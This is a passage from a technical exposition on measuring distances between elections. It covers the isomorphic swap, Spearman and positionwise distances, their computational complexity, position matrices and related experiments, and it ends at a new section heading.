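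The discrete version is also intrinsic, since one can replace the differing votes one by one, but the Spearman version is not. Suppose both voters in one election rank a b c, while in another election one voter ranks a b c and the other ranks c b a. The isomorphic Spearman distance between these elections is 4, and the smallest nonzero distance is 2, so an exact chain would have two steps of length 2. But each such step swaps two neighbouring candidates in a single vote, and the elections are three swaps apart. Boehmer and colleagues found that the four distances in their comparison that are faster to compute are not intrinsic either.

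### The largest possible values

The isomorphic swap distance between two elections with m candidates and n voters is at most n·m(m−1)/4, which is 1,125 for 10 candidates and 50 voters. An averaging argument proves this. For any fixed voter matching, the m! candidate matchings turn each vote in one election into every possible ranking once. On average, a ranking disagrees with the matched vote in the other election on half of the m(m−1)/2 candidate pairs, so the average total over all candidate matchings is n·m(m−1)/4. At least one candidate matching has a total no greater than this average.

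The distance between identity (ID) and uniformity (UN) reaches this bound because every candidate matching gives the same total. By the same reasoning, the maximum Spearman distance is n(m²−1)/3, again between ID and UN. The next table gives the distance per voter from ID to each of the other three compass elections, with ten candidates.

| Distance from ID to | Discrete | Swap | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
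| Stratification (ST) | 0.99993 | 10 | 16 |
| Antagonism (AN) | 0.5 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Uniformity (UN) | 0.9999997 | 22.5 | 33 |

Each column orders the three elections differently. The discrete distance puts AN closest to ID because half of its votes already agree. The other two distances put ST closest because its voters disagree only within each half of the candidates. The swap distance puts AN and UN equally far from ID. The number of swaps from any ranking to a vote, plus the number from that ranking to the vote's reverse, always equals the number of candidate pairs, so the average swap distance from any ranking is the same for two opposite camps as for a completely mixed electorate. The Spearman distance puts AN and UN at different distances from ID.

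The swap distance distinguishes AN from UN in a direct comparison. Boehmer and colleagues have no exact formula for the distance between the two, but they bound it between 9 and 22.5 swaps per voter for ten candidates. They treat the isomorphic swap distance as ideal apart from how hard it is to compute. The table shows that preferring it to the Spearman version is a substantive choice, because the two count the same elections as identical but order elections differently by distance.

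### Testing for isomorphism

An isomorphic distance is 0 exactly when the two elections are isomorphic, so computing it also tests for isomorphism. This test is easy; if it were hard, computing any isomorphic distance would be hard too.

Any isomorphism must match the first voter of E with some voter in E'. That match determines how the candidates are renamed, because the candidate in each position of one vote becomes the candidate in the same position of the other. With n voters, we therefore need to try only n renamings, one for each possible partner. For each renaming, we sort both lists of votes alphabetically and check whether they are the same. With 10 candidates and 50 voters, this means 50 renamings instead of 3,628,800. For E and E', the first vote a b c can only become x y z or y x z. Neither renaming turns E into E', so they are not isomorphic.

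The test runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The corresponding problem for networks, Graph Isomorphism, is to decide whether the vertices of one graph can be relabeled to obtain another, and it is much harder. Strict rankings make the election problem easier because matching one vote to a vote in the other election determines how every candidate must be matched. If votes can contain ties, this advantage disappears and testing for isomorphism is at least as hard as it is for graphs. This is because any graph can be turned into an election whose candidates are the vertices and whose voters are the edges, with each voter ranking the edge's two endpoints joint first and all other vertices joint last. Faliszewski and colleagues also report that deciding whether a small election is isomorphic to some part of a larger one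 is NP-hard.

Isomorphism can also reveal structure in restricted sets of votes. A set of votes is single-peaked if we can order the candidates along a line, such as from left to right, so that each voter's top two, top three and so on form an unbroken stretch. A set is single-crossing if we can order the votes so that, from the first vote to the last, each pair of candidates changes places at most once. Such a set is maximal if adding any further vote would break the rule.

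For a given number of candidates, all maximal single-peaked sets are isomorphic, because one can rename the candidates along one line to match those along the other. This is not true of maximal single-crossing sets, as two examples with four candidates show:

- a b c d; b a c d; b c a d; b c d a; b d c a; d b c a; d c b a
- d c b a; d c a b; d a c b; a d c b; a c d b; a c b d; a b c d

Three different candidates come first somewhere in the top list, but only two do in the bottom list. Renaming cannot change that number.

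### The discrete version is easy but coarse

The same trick works for the isomorphic discrete distance. Some renaming of the candidates always makes a vote of E identical to a vote of E', so the distance is at most n − 1, and the best matching must make at least one pair of votes identical. It is therefore enough to try the n² renamings that do this, one for each pair of votes, and count how many votes the two elections share under each. For E and E', only four of the nine renamings are distinct, and they are the four rows of the first table with a discrete total below 3.

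The discrete distance is easy to compute but not very useful. If voters rank many candidates at random, two elections will typically have at most one vote in common under any renaming, so almost every pair of elections is at the same distance, n − 1. Boehmer and colleagues drew maps with their other distances but not with this one, because the map would have been nearly meaningless.

### Fixing one of the two matchings

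The swap and Spearman versions make finer distinctions between elections but are much harder to compute. It helps to consider the case where we already know one of the two matchings.

If we know the candidate matching, we can compute all three distances in polynomial time. We first compute the distance from each vote in E to each vote in E', which gives a table with n² entries. We then choose one entry from each row and column so that the total is as small as possible. This is the assignment problem, which has standard polynomial-time algorithms.

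If we know the voter matching instead, the Spearman distance leads to an assignment problem for the candidates. Suppose that the three votes of E have the partners y x z, x y z and x y z, in that order. Candidate a takes places 1, 3 and 2 in the votes of E, while y takes places 1, 2 and 2 in their partners, so pairing a with y costs 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The complete table of costs is:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
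| a | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| c | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The smallest total is 2, which comes from matching a with y, b with x and c with z. This method works because the Spearman distance adds a separate contribution for each candidate, so matching a with y contributes the same amount however b and c are matched. The swap distance counts pairs of candidates, so the contribution from matching a with y depends on how all the others are matched, and there is no table of separate contributions to use.

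Faliszewski and colleagues classified the cases as follows.

| Vote distance | Candidate matching known | Voter matching known | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Spearman | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Swap | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Here the question is whether the distance is at most k, and a solution that can be checked quickly is a pair of matchings with a total of at most k. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for either distance would therefore give one for every problem in NP, which would prove that P = NP. Whether P = NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argued in Computational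 Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that AI was unlikely to settle it soon.

### The swap version contains the Kemeny score

The Kemeny score of an election is the smallest total number of swaps needed to turn every vote into the same ranking. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that deciding whether this score is at most k is NP-complete.

A reduction transfers the result to distances between elections. Given an election E, we construct a second election with the same numbers of candidates and voters, in which every voter casts the same vote, and compute the isomorphic swap distance between the two. Because the votes in the second election are identical, the matching of voters does not affect the distance, and we only have to choose the matching of candidates. The possible matchings turn the common vote into every ranking of E's candidates. For each ranking,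 the total is the number of swaps between it and the votes of E. The smallest total is both the isomorphic swap distance and the Kemeny score of E.

The Kemeny score of an election is its isomorphic swap distance from ID. For example, if three voters rank a b c and two rank b c a, making all five votes identical takes at least 4 swaps, so the Kemeny score and the distance from ID are both 4. Any fast method for computing isomorphic swap distances would therefore compute Kemeny scores just as fast.

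Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that the Kemeny score is hard to compute even for elections with only four voters. The reduction from the Kemeny score to the isomorphic swap distance preserves the number of voters, so this distance is also hard to compute when both elections have four voters. There are only 24 ways to match the voters in that case, so the difficulty must come from the number of candidates.

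### The Spearman version hides a logic puzzle

The same reduction fails for the Spearman distance. Here Litvak's rule takes the place of the Kemeny rule, and finding the best ranking under it is an assignment problem. The distance to ID is therefore easy to compute, so a proof of hardness has to use the way the two matchings interact.

Faliszewski and colleagues start from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Its input is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₃ is true", each with three parts, and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. They turn such a list into two elections:

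- For each variable, each election has two candidates. In E one stands for the variable and one for its negation, and in E' one stands for "true" and one for "false". Matching them straight across means that the variable is true, and matching them crosswise means that it is false.
- A very large number of additional voters make any other way of matching these candidates too expensive. They come in pairs that rank a variable's two candidates in opposite orders, so the straight and the crosswise matching cost them the same.
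- Each clause adds three voters to each election. In E', each of the three stands for one part of the clause and ranks at the very bottom the candidate that makes this part true. In E, one of the three ranks three candidates at the bottom, one for each variable in the clause, and the other two rank none of the variable candidates there.
- A long block of dummy candidates separates the bottom from the top, so it costs a lot if a candidate is above the block in one vote and below it in the partner's vote.

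The voter in E who has three candidates at the bottom is paired with one of the voters for the parts of the clause. If the part that voter represents is true, one of the three bottom candidates matches the one at the bottom of the other vote, and the clause's three votes together need four moves across the block. If it is false, they need six. When a choice of values satisfies every clause, each clause needs only four moves. Otherwise, at least one clause needs more, and the total exceeds a limit calculated in advance. Deciding whether the distance is within the limit therefore solves the puzzle.

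The elections in this proof look nothing like real ones. A single clause with three variables produces two elections with 222 candidates and 3,929 voters each. The theorem implies that no algorithm is fast on every input unless P = NP, but it leaves open how hard it is to compare the elections that interest researchers.

### Approximate answers

When an exact answer is too expensive, one can settle for a total that is guaranteed to be within some factor of the smallest one. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that good guarantees are unlikely for both the swap and the Spearman versions. Unless Graph Isomorphism has a polynomial-time algorithm,

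- no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of m^α for any α below 1, where m is the number of candidates;
- no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of n^α for any α at all, where n is the number of voters.

The conference version had established the result for voters only for α below 1.

Both proofs again use a long block of dummy candidates. The proof of the result about candidates starts with two graphs, each with p vertices and q edges, and turns each graph into an election. The vertices become candidates, and each edge becomes a voter who ranks the edge's two endpoints first, then L dummy candidates in a fixed order, then the remaining vertices. If the graphs are isomorphic, the right matching leaves the dummies in place, and the distance is at most qp². If they are not, some vertex must cross the whole block or some dummy must trade places with a vertex, and the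 distance is at least L. If L is large enough, even an approximate distance is enough to distinguish the two cases.

For example, suppose that the graphs have four vertices and four edges, and that an algorithm approximates the distance within a factor of √m, where m is the number of candidates. If the graphs are isomorphic, the distance is at most 64. With L = 16,384 dummies there are 16,388 candidates, so the algorithm returns at most 64 × √16,388, or about 8,193. If the graphs are not isomorphic, it returns at least 16,384.

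The dummies increase the number of candidates, which weakens the guarantee and limits the result to α below 1. For the result about voters, the vertices become voters and the edges become candidates. Adding dummies then doesn't change the number of voters, so the result covers every power of n.

These theorems are weaker than a result that assumes only that P and NP differ, and Faliszewski and colleagues list such a result as a goal for future work. László Babai's 2015 algorithm solves Graph Isomorphism in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. It therefore does not undermine the two theorems, but a polynomial-time algorithm would remove their premise.

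A guarantee proportional to the number of candidates is possible. As with the discrete distance, one tries the n² renamings that make some vote of E identical to some vote of E', finds the best voter matching for each, and keeps the smallest total. For the Spearman distance, this total is less than m times the optimum, which we can call OPT:

1. In the best solution, the n pairs of votes cost OPT in total, so some pair costs at most OPT/n.
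2. One of the renamings makes exactly this pair identical. It differs from the best candidate matching on at most OPT/n candidates, since each of these candidates contributes at least 1 to the cost of the pair.
3. Each of them adds at most m − 1 places in each of the other n − 1 votes.
4. The total is therefore at most OPT + (OPT/n)(m − 1)(n − 1), which is less than m × OPT.

The same procedure guarantees a factor of 2m for the swap distance, by the Diaconis–Graham inequality. The conference version left open whether any guarantee proportional to m was possible.

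The guarantee has little practical value. For ten candidates and the swap distance, it is a factor of 20. Two elections with 10 candidates and 50 voters are never more than 1,125 swaps apart, so a factor of 20 provides new information only if the true distance is below about 56. Also guessing some of the candidate pairs lowers the factor from m to m − c, but it multiplies the running time by about m^(4c+4). With ten candidates and c = 1, that is 100 million, whereas trying every renaming takes only 3.6 million attempts.

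### When one quantity is small

A problem that is NP-complete when every part of the input can grow may still be quick to solve when some quantity, such as the number of candidates, stays small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for such a quantity if an algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the input, multiplied by a factor that depends only on that quantity and can be arbitrarily large.

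When there are few candidates, both the swap and the Spearman versions are tractable, because an algorithm can try all m! candidate matchings and solve an assignment problem for the voters each time.

When there are few voters, the Spearman version is tractable, because one can try all n! voter matchings and solve an assignment problem for the candidates for each one. The swap version is NP-hard even with four voters.

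Suppose we want to know whether the distance is at most k. If k is less than the number of voters, n, a distance of at most k requires at least one pair of votes to agree exactly after the candidates are renamed. We can therefore answer the question in polynomial time by trying the n² renamings that make a vote in one election identical to a vote in the other. If k is at least n, there are at most k! ways to match the voters. For the Spearman distance, we can then find the best renaming for each matching by solving an assignment problem.

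Computing the swap distance requires a further search for each voter matching. A candidate of E is settled if some candidate of E' holds the same places in all the paired votes. A swap of neighbours can settle at most two candidates, so if k swaps are enough, at most 2k candidates are unsettled. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that the first swap can always be one that involves a candidate within k places of an unsettled one. There are at most 8k³ + 4k² such swaps. The algorithm tries each of them, then each possible next swap, and so on for up to k rounds. The number of possibilities, including the choice of voter matching, grows like k^(5k).

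This is more than 14 million for k = 3 and 10⁵⁰ for k = 10. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore present the result as a classification rather than a method to run on a computer, and ask for a faster method.

Computing an election's distance from ID takes much less computation than computing its distance from another arbitrary election. The distance from ID is given by the Kemeny score, which can be computed in a number of steps proportional to 2^m for m candidates, apart from polynomial factors. For ten candidates, 2^m is 1,024, whereas the distance between two arbitrary elections involves 3,628,800 possible renamings of the candidates.

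Faliszewski and colleagues noted that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm for the swap version can reduce the exponential factor to 2ᵒ⁽ᵐ⁾, meaning 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than m, or to 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than √k. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾. These limits no longer follow, because in October 2026 Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered, and formalised the result in the proof checker Lean. OpenAI had announced its own refutation the day before.

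Without their premise, the two limits no longer rule out faster algorithms. The refutation does not provide one for elections, however, and the NP-completeness results still hold, because 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ can grow faster than any polynomial. It also speeds up nothing in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that a computer could store.

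### What the computation costs in practice

In 2019, Faliszewski and colleagues tried to compute the isomorphic Spearman distance with integer programming, in which a general-purpose solver looks for the best whole-number values of many variables under given constraints. Their program has one variable for each pair of voters, one for each pair of candidates, and one for each combination of the two, so two elections with ten candidates and ten voters require more than 10,000 variables. Solving one pair of elections took about 8 seconds with nine candidates and nine voters, and 40 seconds with ten of each. At 40 seconds per pair, comparing 340 elections with one another would take almost 27 days. They left the experiment out of the journal version to keep the paper focused, and noted there that the method had done worse than trying all the renamings.

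They also tested a quick search with no guarantee on the quality of its result. It starts by matching candidates in order of their Borda scores, so the highest-scoring candidate of one election is paired with the highest-scoring candidate of the other. It then finds the candidate that contributes most to the total, swaps its partner with that of a randomly chosen candidate, and keeps the swap if the total falls. For E and E', the search starts by pairing b with x, a with y, and c with z, in descending order of score, and this is already the best matching.

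In tests with 6 candidates and 6 to 16 voters, the totals after 50 rounds were on average at most 1.5 times the true distance. The approximation tended to improve as the number of voters grew. An error of this size could still change which of two elections appears nearer to a third, because a true distance of 40 could come out as 60 and appear larger than a true distance of 50. The tests were also limited to six candidates, for which there are only 720 renamings and the exact distance is easy to compute.

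For larger studies, researchers have used optimised brute force, which Faliszewski and colleagues still regarded as the best practical method in the journal version. Boehmer and colleagues used 340 elections with 10 candidates and 50 voters each. This gives 340 × 339 / 2 = 57,630 pairs of elections, with 10! = 3,628,800 ways to rename the candidates for each pair. Without shortcuts, brute force would have to solve about 209 billion assignment problems, each with 50 voters on either side. Boehmer and colleagues report that this was the largest size for which they could compute the swap distances within a few weeks.

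Adding voters slows the computation much less than adding candidates does, because matching voters is an assignment problem, and the time needed to solve it grows only polynomially. Going from 10 to 12 candidates, by contrast, multiplies the number of renamings by 132. Szufa and colleagues drew their first maps from elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters, where each pair of elections has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ renamings. To compare elections of that size, they replaced the full list of votes with tables that summarise it.

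## The positionwise distance, which compares how often each candidate is ranked where

Szufa and colleagues presented the positionwise distance at a conference in 2020 and gave a fuller account of it in 2025. The distance uses only the number of voters who rank each candidate in each position, not the individual votes. With ten candidates, this comes to 100 numbers per election, regardless of the number of voters.

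### Position matrices

The position matrix of an election has a row for each place and a column for each candidate. Each entry is the number of voters who rank that candidate at that place. For the elections E (with votes a b c, b c a and b a c) and E' (with x y z twice and y x z once), the two matrices side by side are:

| Place | a | b | c | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
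| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In each election, every row and every column adds up to the number of voters, because each voter puts exactly one candidate in each place and each candidate in exactly one place.

The matrix is enough to find the winner under plurality, the Borda rule and any other rule that awards a fixed number of points for each place, but not to work out how many voters prefer b to c, because it does not record which placements occur in the same vote.

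### Moving voters from place to place

Szufa and colleagues compare two columns using the earth mover's distance (EMD). We can think of each column as a line of piles of earth, one pile per place. The work of moving earth is the amount moved times the number of places it moves, and the EMD is the least total work needed to turn one column into the other.

Running sums give this cost directly. Column a is (1, 1, 1), with running sums 1, 2, 3, and column x is (2, 1, 0), with running sums 2, 3, 3. The first running sums differ by 1, so one voter has to cross the boundary between places one and two. The second ones also differ by 1, so one voter has to cross the boundary between places two and three. The EMD is the sum of these differences, 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The costs for all nine pairs of candidates are:

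| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| c | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The positionwise distance is the smallest total cost over all ways of matching the candidates:

POS(E, E') = min [ sum over all candidates c of emd(column of c, column of σ(c)) ],

where σ runs over all candidate matchings. The best choice here matches a with y, b with x and c with z, for a total of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Boehmer and colleagues give 4 for this example, but that is the total for matching a with x, b with y and c with z.

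The distance is a pseudometric. The triangle inequality follows from combining the best matchings, as it does for the isomorphic distances.

### A lower bound on the Spearman and swap distances

The positionwise distance is closely related to the isomorphic Spearman distance. Once we fix a matching of candidates and a matching of voters, the Spearman distance adds up how many places each candidate moves between paired votes. For each single candidate, these moves are one way of turning its column into its partner's column, so they cost at least the EMD. The positionwise distance in effect lets every candidate use a different pairing of the voters, whichever is cheapest for that candidate, while the Spearman distance requires one pairing for all of them. Together with the Diaconis–Graham inequality, this gives

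positionwise ≤ isomorphic Spearman ≤ 2 × isomorphic swap,

where all three distances are in voter counts.

Using separate pairings makes no difference for E and E', because each of the six candidate matchings has the same total under both the positionwise and the Spearman distance. In general, though, the positionwise distance gives only a lower bound on the number of swaps. Two elections that are 500 apart by the positionwise distance are at least 250 swaps apart, but a distance of 0 implies nothing about the number of swaps.

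### Why EMD rather than plain differences

A simpler way to compare two columns is to add up the absolute differences between their entries, which gives the ℓ1 variant of the distance. The entries of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0) differ by 0, 1 and 1, so matching a with y adds 2 to the total. Matching b with x adds 0, and matching c with z adds 2. No other matching gives a smaller total, so the ℓ1 distance between E and E' is 4.

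Szufa and colleagues chose EMD because first place is more like second place than like last place. The ℓ1 variant does not account for this. If one voter swaps two candidates, four entries of the matrix change by 1 each, so the ℓ1 distance between the old and new elections is at most 4, however far apart the two candidates were in the vote. Under EMD, the distance is at most 2 if the candidates were neighbours, but it can be 18 if they were first and last of ten.

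The two variants, EMD and ℓ1, assign distance 0 to exactly the same pairs of elections, so they differ only in the distances they assign to other pairs. Boehmer and colleagues compared them on 340 elections with 10 candidates and 50 voters. The correlation with the isomorphic swap distance was 0.745 for EMD and 0.563 for ℓ1.

### What makes it fast

Position matrices remove the need to match voters. Only the candidates must be matched, which is an assignment problem that standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. The isomorphic Spearman distance also reduces to an assignment problem when the voter matching is known.

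The table of distances between the two elections' candidates has 100 entries for ten candidates and 10,000 for 100 candidates. The number of voters affects the amount of computation only in the initial counting of votes. Szufa and colleagues report that their maps took at most a few hours to compute on a modern desktop computer. Their main dataset contains 480 elections, or 114,960 pairs, with 100 candidates and 100 voters in each election.

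### Fractions instead of counts

Szufa and colleagues define the distance on frequency matrices, which contain the fraction of voters who rank each candidate in each place instead of the number. When both elections have n voters, this divides the distance by n, so E and E' are 2/3 apart instead of 2.

Elections can be compared by frequency even if they have different numbers of voters. If a six-voter election contains every vote of E twice, it has the same frequency matrix as E, and the distance between them is 0. A probability model also has a frequency matrix, whose entries are the probabilities that a random voter ranks each candidate in each place, so one can measure an election's distance from a model without generating any elections.

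Fractions also give the distance a fixed scale for each number of candidates m. The largest possible value is (m² − 1)/3, which is the distance between identity (ID), where all votes are the same, and uniformity (UN), where every candidate is equally frequent at every place. Turning ID into UN spreads the candidate in place i evenly over all m places, with a share of 1/m going to each. This candidate therefore contributes the sum of the distances from place i to all the other places, divided by m. Adding this up over all candidates gives (m² − 1)/3.

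No two elections can be farther apart than this, because the positionwise distance in voter counts never exceeds the isomorphic Spearman distance, which is at most n(m² − 1)/3. If the elections have different numbers of voters, we can first copy the votes until the numbers are equal, which leaves the frequency matrices unchanged. Boehmer and colleagues prove the same bound directly from the matrices.

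Dividing by this maximum gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1. For three candidates the maximum is 8/3, so E and E' are at a normalised distance of 1/4. For ten candidates the maximum is 33.

### From a matrix back to an election

Researchers who work with matrices need to know that each one is the position matrix of some election. This is true of any table of nonnegative whole numbers whose rows and columns all have the same sum. *Properties of Position Matrices and Their Elections* (2023) credits this result to *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections*, which reinterpreted a 1999 theorem by Leep and Myerson about "semi-magic squares".

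An algorithm builds the election one type of vote at a time:

1. Assign a different candidate to each place, using only entries of the matrix that are not zero. This gives a vote.
2. Add as many copies of the vote as the smallest of the entries used allows, and subtract them from the matrix.
3. Repeat until only zeros remain.

Step 1 is always possible. Suppose each row and each column currently adds up to n. Any k rows then contain kn voters in total. Each column contains only n, so the nonzero entries in these rows must span at least k columns. By Hall's theorem, there is then a complete assignment of candidates to places that uses only nonzero entries.

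For the matrix of E, the algorithm might first choose the vote b a c, whose entries are 2, 1 and 2. The smallest is 1, so it adds one copy of that vote. The remaining matrix yields a b c and b c a, so the result is E again.

Each round turns at least one more entry into zero, which limits the number of rounds. With m candidates, the election contains at most m² − 2m + 2 different votes, which is 5 for three candidates and 82 for ten. Szufa and colleagues show that the running time grows no faster than m^4.5.

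For a given number of voters, there may be no election that matches a frequency matrix exactly. Matching UN with ten candidates and 96 voters, for example, would require 9.6 voters to rank each candidate in each position. Szufa and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that finds an election in which every entry is off by less than one voter and the total error is as small as possible. In this example, every entry would be 9 or 10.

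This makes it possible to construct elections to specification. For example, one can average the matrices of two elections and then look for an election with the resulting matrix. The average lies exactly halfway between the two if one first arranges the columns according to the best candidate matching. If everyone votes a b c d in one election and d c b a in the other, the distance between them is 0, but averaging their matrices without rearranging the columns gives antagonism (AN), the election with two opposite camps, which is far from both.

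### How many small steps a distance stands for

The positionwise distance is within a factor of two of a count of elementary steps, whereas the isomorphic swap distance is exactly such a count.

For a fixed number of voters, the smallest nonzero positionwise distance is 2, measured in voter counts. It arises when one voter moves up a place in one candidate's column and one voter moves down a place in another's, between the same two rows. Boehmer and colleagues call a distance α-intrinsic if any two elections can be connected by a chain of steps, each of the smallest nonzero length, whose total length is at most α times the distance between the two elections. They proved that the smallest such α for the positionwise distance is 2. The same is true of the ℓ1 variant, whose smallest step is 4. The isomorphic swap distance meets the condition with α = 1.

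The following case shows why a detour can be necessary. Fifty voters all rank the same ten candidates in the same order, and in a second election one of them swaps the first and last candidates. Each of these two candidates moves nine places in one vote, so the distance is 18, which would equal nine steps of length 2. But one candidate has to climb nine places and the other has to fall nine, and a single step can move a candidate only one place in one vote. A step can move both candidates the right way only when it swaps them with each other, which can happen only once. The chain therefore needs at least 9 + 9 − 1 = 17 steps, with a total length of 34. As the number of candidates grows, the ratio of the chain's length to the distance approaches 2.

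Boehmer and colleagues prove that a factor of 2 is always enough. They show that there are always two candidates and two places, k apart, such that exchanging one voter between them shortens the remaining distance by at least 2k. This exchange takes at most 2k of the smallest steps, whose total length is at most 4k.

A positionwise distance of d between two elections with the same number of voters therefore corresponds to at least d/2 and at most d smallest steps. The distance is thus roughly a count of elementary changes, and no gap requires a large jump to cross. But these are changes to position matrices, and many elections can share a matrix. Two such elections are zero steps apart, however many swaps it takes to turn one into the other.

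### What a position matrix leaves out

Boehmer and colleagues generated all small elections and counted how many the positionwise distance can distinguish. The table compares this count with the number of elections that differ by more than the names of candidates and voters.

| Candidates | Voters | Different elections | Told apart by position matrix | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
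| 3 | 4 | 24 | 23 | 96% |
| 3 | 5 | 42 | 40 | 95% |
| 4 | 3 | 111 | 93 | 84% |
| 4 | 4 | 762 | 465 | 61% |
| 4 | 5 | 4,095 | 1,746 | 43% |

The share falls quickly as elections grow. The positionwise distance ignores how placements in the same vote are connected. Take the small stratification (ST) election with the votes a b c d, a b d c, b a c d and b a d c, and compare it with an election in which two voters rank a b c d and two rank b a d c. In both, a and b each come first twice and second twice, while c and d each come third twice and fourth twice, so the matrices are identical. However, a voter's order of a and b is independent of their order of c and d in the first election and determines it in the second.

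These two elections are 2 swaps apart, out of a possible 12 for this size. Other pairs differ by more. One election might contain each of the six rankings of three candidates once, while another contains a b c, b c a and c a b twice each. Both have the matrix of UN, with 2 in every entry, but three of the six votes in the first election have no exact counterpart in the second, and the isomorphic swap distance is 3, a third of the maximum of 9.

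The effect also appears in models that researchers use to generate elections. Under impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. Another model arranges the candidates on a circle, like meeting times for people in different time zones, and each voter's top two, top three and so on always form an unbroken arc. With eight candidates, only 512 of the 40,320 possible rankings satisfy this condition. Yet if those 512 are equally likely, every candidate appears at every place equally often, as under impartial culture. Elections from the two models therefore appear in the same area of a map. Szufa and colleagues call this "an inherent flaw" of the positionwise distance and describe it as a tradeoff for being able to compute the distance quickly.

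### How many elections share a matrix

Boehmer, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Position Matrices and Their Elections*, examined how much elections with the same position matrix can differ. Ideally, they would have sampled uniformly from all elections with a given matrix. The natural way to do this requires counting those elections, which they proved is #P-complete, even for three voters. This makes it one of the hardest problems among those of counting the solutions to NP problems, although finding a single election with a given matrix is easy.

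The proof turns elections into colourings of a graph's edges. The graph has m vertices on the left, m on the right and three edges at every vertex, each joining the left side to the right. The left vertices represent candidates and the right ones places, and the matrix has a 1 wherever an edge joins a candidate to a place. Every row and column then adds up to 3, so the matrix belongs to elections with three voters. Each vote uses one edge at every vertex, and the three votes together use every edge once. Giving each vote its own colour therefore colours the edges so that no two at the same vertex share a colour. The three colours can be assigned to the votes in six ways, so there are exactly six times as many colourings as elections. The paper also proves that counting such colourings is #P-hard.

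This does not rule out every method of sampling, but the paper uses a simpler one without guarantees. It works like the algorithm for recovering an election, but draws each vote at random from all those the remaining matrix allows and subtracts one copy at a time.

### The experiment with 8 candidates and 80 voters

Boehmer and colleagues applied this method to 480 elections with 8 candidates and 80 voters each. The elections came from 18 models: 80 each from the Mallows and urn models, which can produce anything from near-complete agreement to near-complete disorder, and 20 from each of the others, including impartial culture and several kinds of structured preferences. For every election, they

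1. computed the position matrix;
2. generated 100 pairs of elections with this matrix;
3. computed the isomorphic swap distance within each pair by brute force;
4. recorded the largest of the 100 distances.

For about half of the 480 matrices, the largest distance was more than 20% of the maximum possible for elections of this size. The maximum is 80 × 8 × 7 / 4 = 1,120 swaps, so 20% is 224 swaps, or 2.8 per voter. All of these matrices were close to UN. Near ID, elections with the same matrix were much more alike, as expected, because when nearly all voters agree, there are few ways to rearrange the votes without changing the matrix.

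Taking the largest of 100 values does not seem to exaggerate the problem much. The paper reports that the results were very similar with only 10 pairs, and that averages would not have looked very different. The true maximum is at least as large as the one found.

They also studied elections with 4 candidates and 16 voters, a size small enough to list every election with a given matrix. Close to UN, the largest distance between two elections with the same matrix reached about 50% of the possible maximum, or some 24 swaps out of 48. The smallest distance between two different elections with the same matrix was almost always below 5%.

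### Is the loss small on typical data?

Szufa and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, acknowledge these difficulties but write that on typical datasets, such as their own, "the issues are not significant". They attribute this conclusion to the 2023 paper, but that paper concludes in its closing section that elections with the same matrix "can be very diverse", and that maps based on position matrices may be of limited value for some experiments.

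The numbers do not support the reply as it stands. The experiment's 480 elections come from the same models, in the same proportions, as the 480 in Szufa and colleagues' main dataset. If that dataset is typical, so is this one, and the distances exceeded 20% of the maximum for about half of its elections. The area near UN cannot be set aside as a special case either, because all the real elections that Szufa and colleagues mapped, apart from several sports competitions, are closer to UN than to ID.

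However, the 20% mark overstates how much these elections differ in kind. Only 111 of the 40,320 rankings of eight candidates are within three swaps of a given vote, so among 80 random votes we can expect about 80 × 111 / 40,320 = 0.2 to be that close. By this rough calculation, even two elections drawn from impartial culture would usually be more than 20% apart, although the same model generated both. Part of the distance that the experiment found near UN must therefore come from the small number of voters, not from information missing from the matrices.

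Another test in the 2023 paper supports the reply. Boehmer and colleagues checked whether any matrix in the dataset could come from a single-peaked election or from either of two kinds of group-separable election, in which voters' preferences follow a common tree of candidate features. This was possible only when the original election already had that structure. However, an unstructured election's matrix could still be very close to that of a structured election, as with preferences on a circle.

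Two elections at positionwise distance 0 can differ even in whether they have a Condorcet winner. Of the 480 elections, 94 had no Condorcet winner, but for 92 of these, another election with the same matrix does have one. On average, 2.6 different candidates could be the Condorcet winner for a given matrix, and for 120 matrices the number was four or more.

The loss does not affect the scores of plurality or Borda winners, since the matrix determines them. But a small positionwise distance near UN is weak evidence that two elections are similar in anything that depends on head-to-head comparisons or on which candidates the same voters support, so it would be sensible to check the result against a distance that uses this information.

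## Distances built on head-to-head counts and on Borda scores

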